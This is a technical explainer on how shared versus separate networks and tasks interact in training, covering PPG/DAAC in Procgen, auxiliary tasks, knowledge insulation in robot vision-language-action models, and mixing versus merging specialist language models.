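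PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO with a shared network on nearly every Procgen game, partly because the policy and value tasks need different amounts of training. An ordinary shared network has to train both equally often, and shared PPO did best with three passes over each batch of data. With separate phases, one pass was almost always enough for the policy, while the value task kept benefiting from more passes, up to about six, in the auxiliary phase. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, which suggests that it still disturbs the policy somewhat. *DNA* (2022) uses a similar scheme because policy learning is much noisier than value learning.

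Raileanu and Fergus keep value gradients out of the policy network entirely. In their DAAC design, the policy network has a second head that predicts the advantage of each action, using targets calculated from a separate value network. The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behavior in the same situation, so it should depend less on how many steps remain than the value does. An extended version, IDAAC, adds a discriminator, a small network trained to predict which of two moments in an episode came first. The policy's trunk learns features that don't reveal this order to the discriminator, which should remove information about the time left.

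The table gives average scores over the 16 games, with shared PPO set to 100 in each column.

| | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Each score except the baseline varied by about 6 points between runs, so the discriminator gave no clear improvement. PPG did better than Raileanu and Fergus's methods on training levels in their own figures, although they write that their methods beat all the others there too. This fits their argument, since PPG lets the value task shape the policy's features and does better on familiar levels but worse on new ones.

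They also tested parts of the design on four games. An agent with an advantage head did worse when value gradients could still reach the policy network. An agent with a separate value network also did worse when its policy network learned to predict value instead of advantage. Both results suggest that predicting value was itself part of the problem, beyond any interference between the two losses.

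### What each network learns when separated

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined the features learned by the actor (the policy part) and the critic (the value part). They estimated mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one quantity by observing another. The table shows how the information in the features changed when PPO on Procgen used two separate trunks instead of one shared trunk.

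| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The policy network kept less information about the level, and the value network kept more, as Raileanu and Fergus's argument predicts. Garcin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an agent's average return can fall between its training levels and the full range:

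fall in return ≤ √(2D² × I / number of training levels)

I is the information that the policy's features contain about the level, and D is twice the largest possible return. In Ninja, D is 20, so with 200 levels the limit on the fall in return is 2√I. Features that identify the level perfectly have I = log 200 = 5.3, so the return can fall by at most 4.6 out of a maximum of 10. If I = 0, the return cannot fall. Because the limit depends on the square root of I, the measured 20% reduction in I lowers the limit by only about 11%.

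Their example of an assembly line shows why one set of features may not suit both tasks. An agent accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The right action depends only on whether the current part is good, while the value under perfect play depends on how many parts are left. With three more parts to come, the value is the same whether the current part is good or defective, so the most compressed features for predicting value would not distinguish the two cases. An agent with only those features could do no better than reject everything. A large enough trunk could hold both kinds of information, but the policy head would then also receive details that should not affect its output.

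Separate networks also have about twice as many weights, but this doesn't explain their advantage, because in Garcin and colleagues' tests separated PPO still outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights. Cobbe and colleagues, however, found that separation ruins PPO on the same benchmark. Garcin and colleagues used a separate optimiser (the procedure that sets the size of each step) for each network, which may be part of the reason, but the disagreement remains unexplained. They also found that adding an advantage head to the policy network made no noticeable difference, although Raileanu and Fergus had thought it necessary. The evidence for separating the networks is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement for the value signal.

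The policy network's 37% gain in value information occurred even though no value gradient reached it. Garcin and colleagues traced the gain to the training data. The value estimates affect which actions training reinforces, and therefore which situations the agent encounters. Those situations contained more information about value, while the share of that information that the policy network extracted hardly changed. Two tasks can therefore influence each other through the data even when their networks share no weights.

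PPG is also puzzling because it trains the policy network on value more heavily than shared PPO does, yet performs better. The amount of data in each auxiliary phase seems to explain this. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the phase uses many times more data than a policy round. When Garcin and colleagues varied the amount, performance rose only if the value training used large, diverse batches. They infer that such batches teach the network features of value that hold across levels, rather than facts about particular levels.

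### Tasks added only to shape the trunk

The value estimate at least helps to train the policy. Researchers have also added tasks whose outputs have no use except to improve the shared features. The best-known early example is UNREAL, from Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. Rewards are rare in many games, so an agent can play for a long time with little to learn from. UNREAL adds three sources of gradients:

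- Pixel control divides the image into a 20 × 20 grid and learns, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels most. The agent never carries out these 400 policies.
- Reward prediction looks at three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of its examples end in a reward, however rare rewards are in play.
- Value replay trains the value estimate again on recent experience.

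These tasks all share the agent's image-processing layers, and training adds their weighted losses to the main loss. On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and arenas, the extra tasks raised the average final score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. UNREAL reached the ordinary agent's best score about ten times faster on average. These figures come from the best few of many training runs, but the extra tasks also made the results less sensitive to settings.

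Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with reconstructing the input image. On three maze levels, reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than training with no extra task. They suspected that reconstruction put too much focus on irrelevant scenery, since rewarding objects appear rarely and take up little of the image. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and pixel control, in which the network learns to control those changes, worked best.

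Later work supports that suspicion. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) reports that reconstruction works well in scenes with little distraction, but otherwise pushes the trunk to keep everything in the image, even what is irrelevant. It instead uses a mask to reconstruct only the parts that matter for the task. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) replaces the pixel reconstruction used in older agents with an adversarial objective. In tests with unfamiliar videos playing behind simulated robots, its method had the highest average return of those compared and the best result on four of six tasks.

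An auxiliary task can also predict the network's own future features instead of reproducing every pixel. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found such a task crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that it helps to preserve information when the reward reveals little. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) places a small adapter between the shared features and the self-prediction task, so that the task constrains the features less directly. Garcin and colleagues found that predicting how the game would change tended to help PPG but not PPO, which uses smaller batches. A task that made the policy's features reflect differences in value generally lowered scores.

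Information can also help more as a prediction target than as an input. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a navigation agent that did significantly better when it had to predict depth than when it received a depth map as an extra input. Caruana saw a similar difference with the pneumonia lab results. But an auxiliary task is not guaranteed to help the main one, as *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and someone still has to tune its weight.

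### Why sharing helped in Go and hurt in Procgen

The best-supported explanation is the amount and variety of data. Memorised results were a problem in Go too. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a separate value network on complete human games. Successive positions differ by one stone but share the same final result, so the network could memorise each game's result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. After training on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, the error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data. The AlphaGo Zero comparison used two million games, while a Procgen agent trains repeatedly on the same 200 levels.

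These errors show that varied data can stop a value network from memorising. The idea that sharing helped in Go for the same reason is an inference. When the AlphaGo Zero researchers trained a shared network on human games, they multiplied the value loss by 0.01 to avoid overfitting, and the error on new games was only 0.185. But that network was also larger than the 2016 network and of a newer type, so the result does not isolate the effect of sharing or of the low weight.

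Other differences between the games probably matter, although none of these studies tested them separately. A Go board shows almost everything that determines the result, and knowing whether a group of stones can survive, for example, helps with both choosing a move and predicting the winner. A Procgen screen may show only part of a level, so the value can depend on things the agent can't see. AlphaGo Zero's policy also learns from detailed search results, which are less noisy than the rewards that train PPO.

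AlphaGo Zero and PPO agents also differ in whether they use the value estimate after training. AlphaGo Zero uses it throughout its search, so a more accurate estimate directly improves its play, even if the policy head gets slightly worse. A PPO agent chooses actions from its policy alone, so a better value estimate doesn't make up for a worse policy. A direct test of the data explanation would be to train shared and separate networks on a few hundred Go games and on 10,000 Procgen levels, and check whether the better design changed in either case.

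## Robot models in which learning to move damages language understanding

Game-playing agents usually start with random weights, so early training has nothing useful to overwrite. Many robot models instead start with a trunk already trained on images and text from the web. Engineers add an untrained part that produces movements, then train the model on recordings of robots at work. This training can damage what the trunk learned earlier. The robot may then move smoothly but pick up the wrong object because it ignores the instruction.

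### A language model with a part for movement

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to control a robot. It receives camera images, an instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and it outputs a short sequence of movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which wrote movements as text tokens and learned from robot and web data together.

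When movements are represented as tokens, the trunk can learn them by next-token prediction, just as it learned text. But rounding makes the movements less exact, and producing tokens one at a time is slow. π0-FAST, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a scheme called FAST to compress movements into fewer tokens. It still takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

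The company's π0 model instead has an action expert, a smaller network that outputs continuous numbers. π0 can update its movements 10 times a second, compared with 1.3 times for π0-FAST. The action expert acts as a head, but it receives features from every layer of the trunk. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the expert has 300 million weights and the language part of the trunk has 2 billion.

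The expert learns by flow matching. Training blends a recorded movement a with random noise ω, and the expert learns to predict the difference between them:

blend = τa + (1 − τ)ω
flow loss = ‖(ω − a) − prediction‖²

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. If the recorded position of a joint is 0.6, the noise is 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the expert receives 0.8 and should output 0.4. To control the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in a few small steps, until only a movement is left.

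### How an untrained part can damage a trained one

The expert's weights are random at first, and the gradient of the flow loss passes through them to reach the trunk. If the expert multiplies one of the trunk's features by 0.5 and the result is too low, training raises the feature. If the random weight had been −0.5, the same error would have lowered it. The first changes to the trunk therefore depend partly on chance, yet they alter features that the trunk may need to connect words with objects.

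The flow loss also does little to repair the damage. In recordings of people clearing a table, the image alone often makes the next movement fairly predictable, so a model can lower its loss without using the instruction much. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) shows a robot that was told to put a spoon in the dish container but instead picked up a piece of trash, which would also be a sensible move when clearing a table. The company suggests that the expert's gradients interfere with language processing, so the model learns other correlations first. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, compare this to a tennis player who practices a backhand and becomes worse at understanding the trainer.

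A comparison by Driess and colleagues supports this explanation. They also trained a model that generates continuous movements with the trunk's own weights, with only small new input and output layers for actions. This model followed instructions better than π0, which had a whole new expert.

### A gradient that stops at the trunk

Driess and colleagues call their remedy knowledge insulation. The action expert uses the trunk's features, but a stop-gradient prevents the flow loss from changing them. The trunk learns to predict the same movements, encoded as FAST tokens, and continues to train on ordinary image and text data.

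The trunk and the expert interact only through attention, the operation by which one token's features draw on another's. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value it takes in. With the stop-gradient, written sg, the equations are

P_bb = softmax(Q_b K_bᵀ + A)
(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax((Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ) + A)
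trunk output = P_bb V_b
expert output = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

- The subscript b marks tokens that the trunk (backbone) processes, and a marks those that the action expert processes.
- Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. Q_a K_bᵀ therefore contains the dot product of every action query with every trunk key.
- A is a mask. It adds 0 where one token may read another and −∞ where it may not.
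- Softmax turns each row of scores into shares that add up to 1. A score of −∞ becomes a share of zero.
- P_ab holds the shares that action tokens give to trunk tokens, and P_aa holds the shares they give to one another. Trunk tokens give no share to action tokens, so information flows only from the trunk to the expert.
- sg(x) has the same value as x, but training treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

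The stop-gradient appears twice because the flow loss could otherwise change the trunk through either the values that the expert reads or the keys that determine how much it reads from each token.

Suppose an action token puts 0.8 of its attention on a trunk token with value 5 and 0.2 on itself, with value 1. Its output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If the target is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the gradient on the output is 2 × (4.2 − 3) = 2.4. In ordinary joint training, the gradient on the trunk token's value would be 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, so training would lower that value. With the stop-gradient, this gradient is zero. The expert can still reduce the error by lowering its own value or by changing its query to put less attention on the trunk token.

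The full objective is the token loss plus α times the flow loss. Because these losses now train different weights, α no longer sets a trade-off between them in the trunk, and Driess and colleagues use α = 1. Separate policy and value networks also train different weights on each loss, but they share no features, whereas the action expert still uses everything the trunk computes.

The mask also stops the expert from reading the action tokens. These tokens encode the movement the expert is supposed to predict, so without the mask it could copy the answer during training. It couldn't do this when the robot acts, because the robot doesn't generate the tokens then.

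### Why the trunk needs its own lessons in movement

Driess and colleagues write that blocking the gradient is sensible "if and only if" the trunk also learns to predict actions directly. Otherwise no loss would train the trunk to represent the features needed to control a robot. A trunk trained on captions might represent that a picture contains a drawer, but not exactly where the handle is relative to the gripper. The expert can combine the trunk's features in new ways, but it can't recover information they don't contain. To predict the action tokens, the trunk has to represent enough about the scene to work out the movement, and the expert can then use the same features.

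A model with a frozen trunk scored 0% in the robot tests, although its language knowledge was intact. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST tokens with a simpler scheme that rounds every number separately, the model did worse, but still better than one trained only on continuous movements.

### Tests on physical robots

The main tests gave each model ten attempts at each task. In one, a robot arm in an unfamiliar setting had to open a drawer, put objects in it and close it. The insulated model scored higher than the jointly trained model, which used the same losses but no stop-gradient (p = 0.049, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the models were equally good). It also beat π0-FAST (p = 0.030) and, by a wide margin, both π0 and the frozen trunk (p < 0.001). At folding shirts it again clearly beat π0 and the frozen trunk, but its differences from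 the jointly trained model (p = 0.083) and π0-FAST (p = 0.782) were not significant. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against freezing the trunk than for using the stop-gradient.

On a table-clearing task with 12 objects, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. Most of this speedup probably came from the action tokens, because π0-FAST learned about as quickly as the insulated model. Training on both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation per step, but the faster learning more than offsets this. Once trained, the insulated model cleared the table in about half the time π0-FAST took.

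Stopping the gradient improved instruction following most clearly when the training data contained no general images and text. When the data included them, jointly trained models could also follow instructions well. Likewise, when a mobile robot had to put objects it had never seen into a drawer, web data helped most, and stopping the gradient made a significant difference when there were no web data. Stopping the gradient and adding web data therefore seem to have some of the same benefits. Kadam and Parsa report that in tests of the related π0.5 model, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

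Public benchmarks show smaller differences. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. The insulated model and π0 each averaged about 94% on the four parts of the simulated LIBERO benchmark for which both have scores. A high LIBERO score may be weak evidence of language understanding since, as Kadam and Parsa point out, some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

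### Systems that kept or changed the method

Physical Intelligence arrived at insulation in stages. According to Stulp and colleagues, the company first trained π0.5 on action tokens, then added the action expert in a second phase. The insulated version combined the two phases, and the later π0.6 used the same approach.

Other developers adopted insulation in 2026. *DM0* (2026) blocks the expert's gradient when training on robot data, while its trunk learns action tokens. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for simulated laboratory work by first teaching the trunk action tokens, then adding an expert behind a stop-gradient. The robot succeeded in 71.1% of attempts in familiar conditions and 70.0% in altered ones, about seven points more than the next best model in both. The researchers published no scores for the same model without insulation, so the stop-gradient's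 contribution is unknown.

*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) ran that comparison on a real two-armed robot, with 150 attempts per version across six tasks. When the model also learned to predict the next step of the task in words, insulation raised success from 24.7% to 28.0%. Without that extra task, it raised success from 17.3% to 26.0%. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance and the larger one is only suggestive. The researchers started from a released π0.5 model, which already had a trained action expert, so any benefit probably had little to do with the random gradients of a new, untrained one.

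*APT* (2026) deals with the random weights more directly by training the action expert before connecting it to the trunk for joint training. Its average score on one set of benchmark tasks was 19, or 27 when training also adjusted the trunk, compared with 11 for π0.5. These systems differ in too many ways for the scores to isolate the effect of training the expert first.

### Evidence for full joint training

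The Chinese company X Square Robot dropped the stop-gradient. Its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares four ways of training a model on five real-robot tasks, with 70,000 steps for each method. Joint training achieved 57.0% average task progress, compared with 49.6% for starting with insulation and then switching to joint training, 36.6% for joint training without action tokens, and 31.9% for insulation throughout. The insulated expert learned more slowly and finished with a higher flow loss, so it fitted the movements less well.

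The company also measured how much each loss changed the trunk. After early training, the flow loss supplied only about 5% of the update, and its gradient tended to point in a similar direction to the action-token gradient. This is evidence against a lasting conflict between the two ways of learning to move, though damage in the first steps is still possible.

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, found that the connection between trunk and expert can matter more than the stop-gradient. They tested three designs on real robots, with 50 attempts at each of three tasks. When the expert could attend to all the features in the trunk's last layer, joint training achieved 11.7% progress, and insulation with action tokens raised this to 32.6%. Joint training reached 61.4% when the model first compressed the trunk's features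 into a short summary that adjusts the expert's layers. The gradient still reached the trunk in that design, so it need not be harmful. The researchers did not test the compressed connection with a stop-gradient, which might have done better.

Insulating the trunk may make little difference during fine-tuning. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports an average success rate on LIBERO of 97.05% with insulation and 97.20% without it, with the trunk learning action tokens in both cases. Training only the action expert gave 93.05%.

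*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most systematic comparison. It varies the stop-gradient and the action tokens independently, and keeps the image and text training in every version. The table shows average progress along a driving route or through a robot-arm task, all in simulation.

| | Tokens, insulated | Tokens, joint | No tokens, insulated | No tokens, joint |
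|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts trained from the start | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Driving, trunk trained first | 64.8% | 64.6% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Driving, expert trained first | 59.7% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Robot arm, rebuilt π0.5 | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

When the trunk was not trained on action tokens, insulation did worse than joint training in every row, which supports the condition that Driess and colleagues set. However, Hancock and colleagues list two driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that block the expert's gradient or freeze the trunk without training it on action tokens. When the trunk was trained on action tokens, joint training did better than insulation in four rows and about equally well in the other. In that row, the trunk had learned action tokens before the expert was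 added, much as in π0.5.

Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The rebuilt π0.5 also learned mainly from a 350-hour robot dataset. The published π0.5, trained with more than 10,000 hours of robot data, scored 40.0% on the same arm tasks in another team's tests, higher than all four rebuilt versions. Progress can also hide other problems. With action tokens, the jointly trained driving models in the second and third rows caused more collisions than the insulated ones.

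Joint training can therefore match insulation at moving a robot, and in several tests it does much better. It is less clear whether joint training preserves language equally well. When Hancock and colleagues trained both parts from the start with action tokens, the models' written explanations of their driving passed an automatic check 64.7% of the time with insulation and 64.9% without it. But explaining a traffic scene tests only a small part of what a trunk learned from the web.

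### Changes that the stop-gradient does not prevent

Insulation blocks only the expert's gradient, so the trunk still changes through its own losses, and learning action tokens can also overwrite general knowledge. X Square Robot's finished model scored 15.0 points lower than the original vision-language model on RealWorld VQA, a test of questions about everyday images, and 5.5 points lower on another general test. It scored 21.8 points higher at locating objects for a robot to handle and 11.0 points higher at judging where to place things.

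The company trained this model jointly, but a stop-gradient would probably not have prevented most of the loss. In the four-way comparison, all the methods scored similarly on image questions, with insulation only slightly ahead. Early trials also showed that learning action tokens could substantially lower the trunk's scores on questions about robot scenes. In response, the company added 12 million examples that link robot views to questions about objects and positions. Such data mainly protect the abilities they train, so a trunk can get better at finding cups on a table while getting worse at answering other questions.

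Even if training preserves the trunk's language features, the action expert may not use them. The flow loss trains the expert to reproduce recorded movements, and if the image predicts those movements well enough, the expert can learn to give the instruction little weight. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their insulated model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data. Engineers can test for this by putting a spoon and a piece of trash within the robot's reach and asking for each in turn, without changing anything else in the scene.

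## One language model trained on mathematics, code, science, instructions and tool use

Developers of general language models want one model to solve equations, write programs, answer science questions, follow detailed instructions and operate software tools. Training a robot model poses a related problem, because it has to keep its language skills while it learns to move, but here all the tasks involve text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at any one of these tasks. To teach one model all of them, developers can mix the tasks in one training run, or train a specialist for each task and combine the specialists afterwards.

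*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, on 14 million examples. They then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for five specialists, trained for 400 steps each, and one mixed model, trained for 1,000 steps.

All rewards came from automatic checks. A mathematics answer had to match the known one, a program had to pass tests, and a science answer had to be the correct option. A response to a list of instructions earned a reward only if it followed all of them, and the reward for tool use depended on the final state of a simulated environment. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, and training favored answers that scored above the average for their prompt. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the advantage, which is the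 reward minus that average, is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one, before rescaling.

### Two ways to combine specialists

The cheapest way is to merge the weights. All five specialists start from the same fine-tuned model, so an engineer can subtract its weights θ₀ from a specialist's to find the changes Δ that training made. Plain averaging then gives

merged weights = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + Δ₅) / 5

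Suppose the specialists changed one weight by +0.05, +0.03, −0.02, 0 and 0. The average change is +0.012, less than a quarter of the first specialist's change. Task arithmetic adds the changes and multiplies the sum by a chosen factor, so a factor of 1 gives +0.06. TIES drops the smallest changes, finds which sign has the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign, which gives +0.04. TIES removes disagreements after training, whereas gradient projection removes them during training.

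The other way is distillation, in which one student model learns from several teachers. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training lowers

loss at one position = Σ s(v) log( s(v) / t(v) )

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. It is zero when they agree. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies one reward for a whole answer, while a teacher supplies a target for every token.

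This version is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from its own answers. A student that only copied its teachers' answers would get no guidance on recovering from its own mistakes, which *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives as a reason for the on-policy method.

Plain averaging of the weights had a mean score of 53.7 across nine tests, compared with 60.2 for task arithmetic and 61.0 for TIES. Copying the teachers' answers scored 60.5, and on-policy distillation did best with 61.6. Its lead over TIES is small, and merging weights, as TIES does, needs no further training.

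### Scores and costs

The table shows one test for each kind of task and the average over all nine tests. The combined model is the one the researchers made by on-policy distillation.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFBench) | Tool use (BFCL v3) | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.7 | 16.5 | 20.1 | 11.9 | 29.7 | 16.8 |
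| After fine-tuning | 51.3 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 70.4 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 40.1 | 50.3 | 55.3 |
| Code specialist | 55.2 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 39.5 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
| Science specialist | 56.4 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Instruction specialist | 60.5 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| Tool-use specialist | 54.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 40.8 | 59.1 | 51.4 |
| Combined model | 74.5 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
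| Mixed model | 73.4 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 |

The combined and mixed models' scores are too close to rank them. Both scored well above every specialist on average, and the mixed model beat the matching specialist on six of the nine tests despite having less practice at each task. Its 1,000 steps covered 128,000 prompts. If the batches followed the proportions of the data, about 32,000 of those were mathematics problems, compared with 51,200 for the mathematics specialist. The other tasks must therefore have helped with mathematics.

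Some specialists improved at tasks they weren't trained on. Training on mathematics raised the science score more than training on science did, perhaps because these science questions depend more on calculation than on knowledge. Training on instructions raised the mathematics score by nine points. The other four kinds of training alone barely improved tool use, yet both multitask models beat the tool-use specialist at it. The researchers argue that the other skills become useful once the model also has practice at calling tools.

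Merging specialists did not always improve both skills. A TIES merge of only the mathematics and code specialists scored 80.3 on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 77.7 for the mathematics specialist. But it scored 60.4 on the code test in the table, compared with 65.0 for the code specialist.

The mixed run took 10,050.6 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The five specialists took 15,778.5 and the distillation 1,451.9, a total of 17,230.4, so the mixed run used 58.3% as many GPU hours. If the weights were merged instead of distilling, the figure would be about 64%. To make the number of steps equal, the researchers also stopped each specialist after 200 steps and merged the results. This model averaged 57.0, about four points below the mixed one.

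GPU hours measure total processor use rather than elapsed time. The five specialists can train at the same time, and the slowest, for code, took 6,404.4 GPU hours. If every run had the same number of processors, training all five specialists and then doing the distillation could take about 78% as long as the mixed run, though a developer would need five times as many processors while the specialists trained.

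### Gains and losses on 30 competition problems

On the 2025 AIME, the mixed model scored three points higher than the mathematics specialist. The competition has 30 problems, and each model tried every problem 64 times. According to the text of *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on 3, but the paper's list of scores shows 12 better, 9 worse and 9 tied. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because one extra success in 64 attempts changes a score by 0.016, which would be visible in the list's two decimal places. The listed scores average close to the published benchmark results, so the list is probably right and the counts in the text are probably wrong.

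Mixed training raised the model's average but made it worse at many problems. The specialist solved one problem in 81% of its attempts, and the mixed model solved it in 58%. On another problem, the success rate fell from 91% to 70%. The mixed model did better on others, with the success rate rising from 5% to 55% on one problem and from 42% to 91% on another.

Four problems account for the mixed model's whole improvement. On the other 26, the specialist averages 76.0% and the mixed model 73.5%. Leaving out the four largest gains is a deliberately harsh test, but it shows that a three-point lead on 30 problems is weak evidence about mathematical ability in general. The result also weakens the paper's conclusion that the tasks interfere only slightly, because gains on some problems can offset losses on others in the average.

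### A weaker check on its own reasoning

The mixed model showed its clearest weakness when the researchers asked each model to judge its own work. In an answer check, the model saw a question and its own final answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. In a reasoning check, it saw the question and its own reasoning without the final answer, and judged whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer. The researchers scored these verdicts using the known answers and counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection.

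| Model | Mathematics reasoning | Instruction reasoning | Code reasoning | Science reasoning | Average reasoning check | Average answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 91.8 | 72.3 | 95.7 | 73.4 | 83.3 | 71.8 |
| Merged weights | 93.3 | 79.1 | 95.8 | 61.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Combined by distillation | 91.2 | 66.5 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| Mixed | 86.2 | 27.5 | 76.1 | 42.6 | 58.1 | 73.9 |

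The mixed and combined models were 0.4 points apart on the nine tests but 23 points apart on the reasoning check. An ordinary benchmark table would miss this difference because benchmarks score only final answers. The training rewards were also based only on final answers, so they did not directly reward the model for staying good at judging reasoning. The difference would matter to a developer who wanted the model to discard its own faulty solutions instead of showing them.

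The cause of the 27.5 score is less clear. The mixed model met the instructions on about 93.5% of these prompts. If the score is the percentage of correct verdicts, approving every answer would have scored about 93.5, so the model must have rejected most of its good answers or failed to give a readable verdict. The researchers argue that reasoning checks suit instruction tasks badly because a model can approve a sensible plan and miss that the final text broke a rule, but wrongly approving answers can't explain such a low score.

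The two faults are different, and either would matter, but neither necessarily means that the model can't follow an argument. Each model also checked its own reasoning, and the mixed model's reasoning may have become harder to judge. Having all the models check the same solutions, and counting unreadable verdicts separately, would narrow down the cause. The researchers used only one wording for each kind of check, so they should also try others.

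### What tasks share inside a model

The reason tasks can help and hurt each other in the same run may lie in the parts they share. *To Mix or To Merge* compared which weights each specialist had changed in one of the middle layers. Training had changed roughly 30% of them. For any two specialists, about 64% of the weights changed in one were also changed in the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. The changes tended to point in the same direction, though only modestly, and most consistently among mathematics, code and science. Merging the specialists may work because they changed many of the same weights without strongly opposing one another.

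Wang and colleagues measured activity instead of changes, and found that most units active for one of 15 language tasks were also active for others. Some were active for all 15. They called a unit active if its average output was clearly different from zero. They also found extensive overlap using a second measure, based on how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions.

They then added eight small experts and let the model use four for each task. The tasks still had to share experts, since 15 tasks using four experts each average 7.5 tasks per expert. The order of training mattered more than the sharing. With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored about seven points lower after learning the tasks one at a time than after learning them together. Training on later tasks can overwrite shared weights when it no longer includes examples from earlier tasks.

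Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, asked whether overlap predicts such damage. They used four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights, and two datasets each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating. To find the parts that matter for a task, they hid key words in the input and estimated how much each connection carried the effect to the output:

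importance = | average of (gradient at the receiving part × change in its input) |

If hiding a word changes an input by 0.5, and the score changes by 2 for each unit of that input, the connection's importance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The researchers kept the 400 most important connections for each task. Disrupting these lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for the same number of random connections, so the estimate identifies connections that matter to performance.

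The researchers fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on a different kind of task, for 24 pairs in all. Performance on the second task generally fell, and it tended to fall further when the two tasks shared more of their important connections. But overlap alone is a poor predictor. In the 1-billion-weight Llama model, fine-tuning on sentiment cut performance on the other tasks by an average of 81%, while fine-tuning on translation or question answering cut it by 11%, even though the average overlap was almost the same (29% and 28%). Learning to reply with a one-word label may do more harm than learning to write sentences. Similar tasks can also help each other at about the same level of overlap. Fine-tuning that model on one question-answering dataset nearly tripled its score on the other, with an overlap of 31%.

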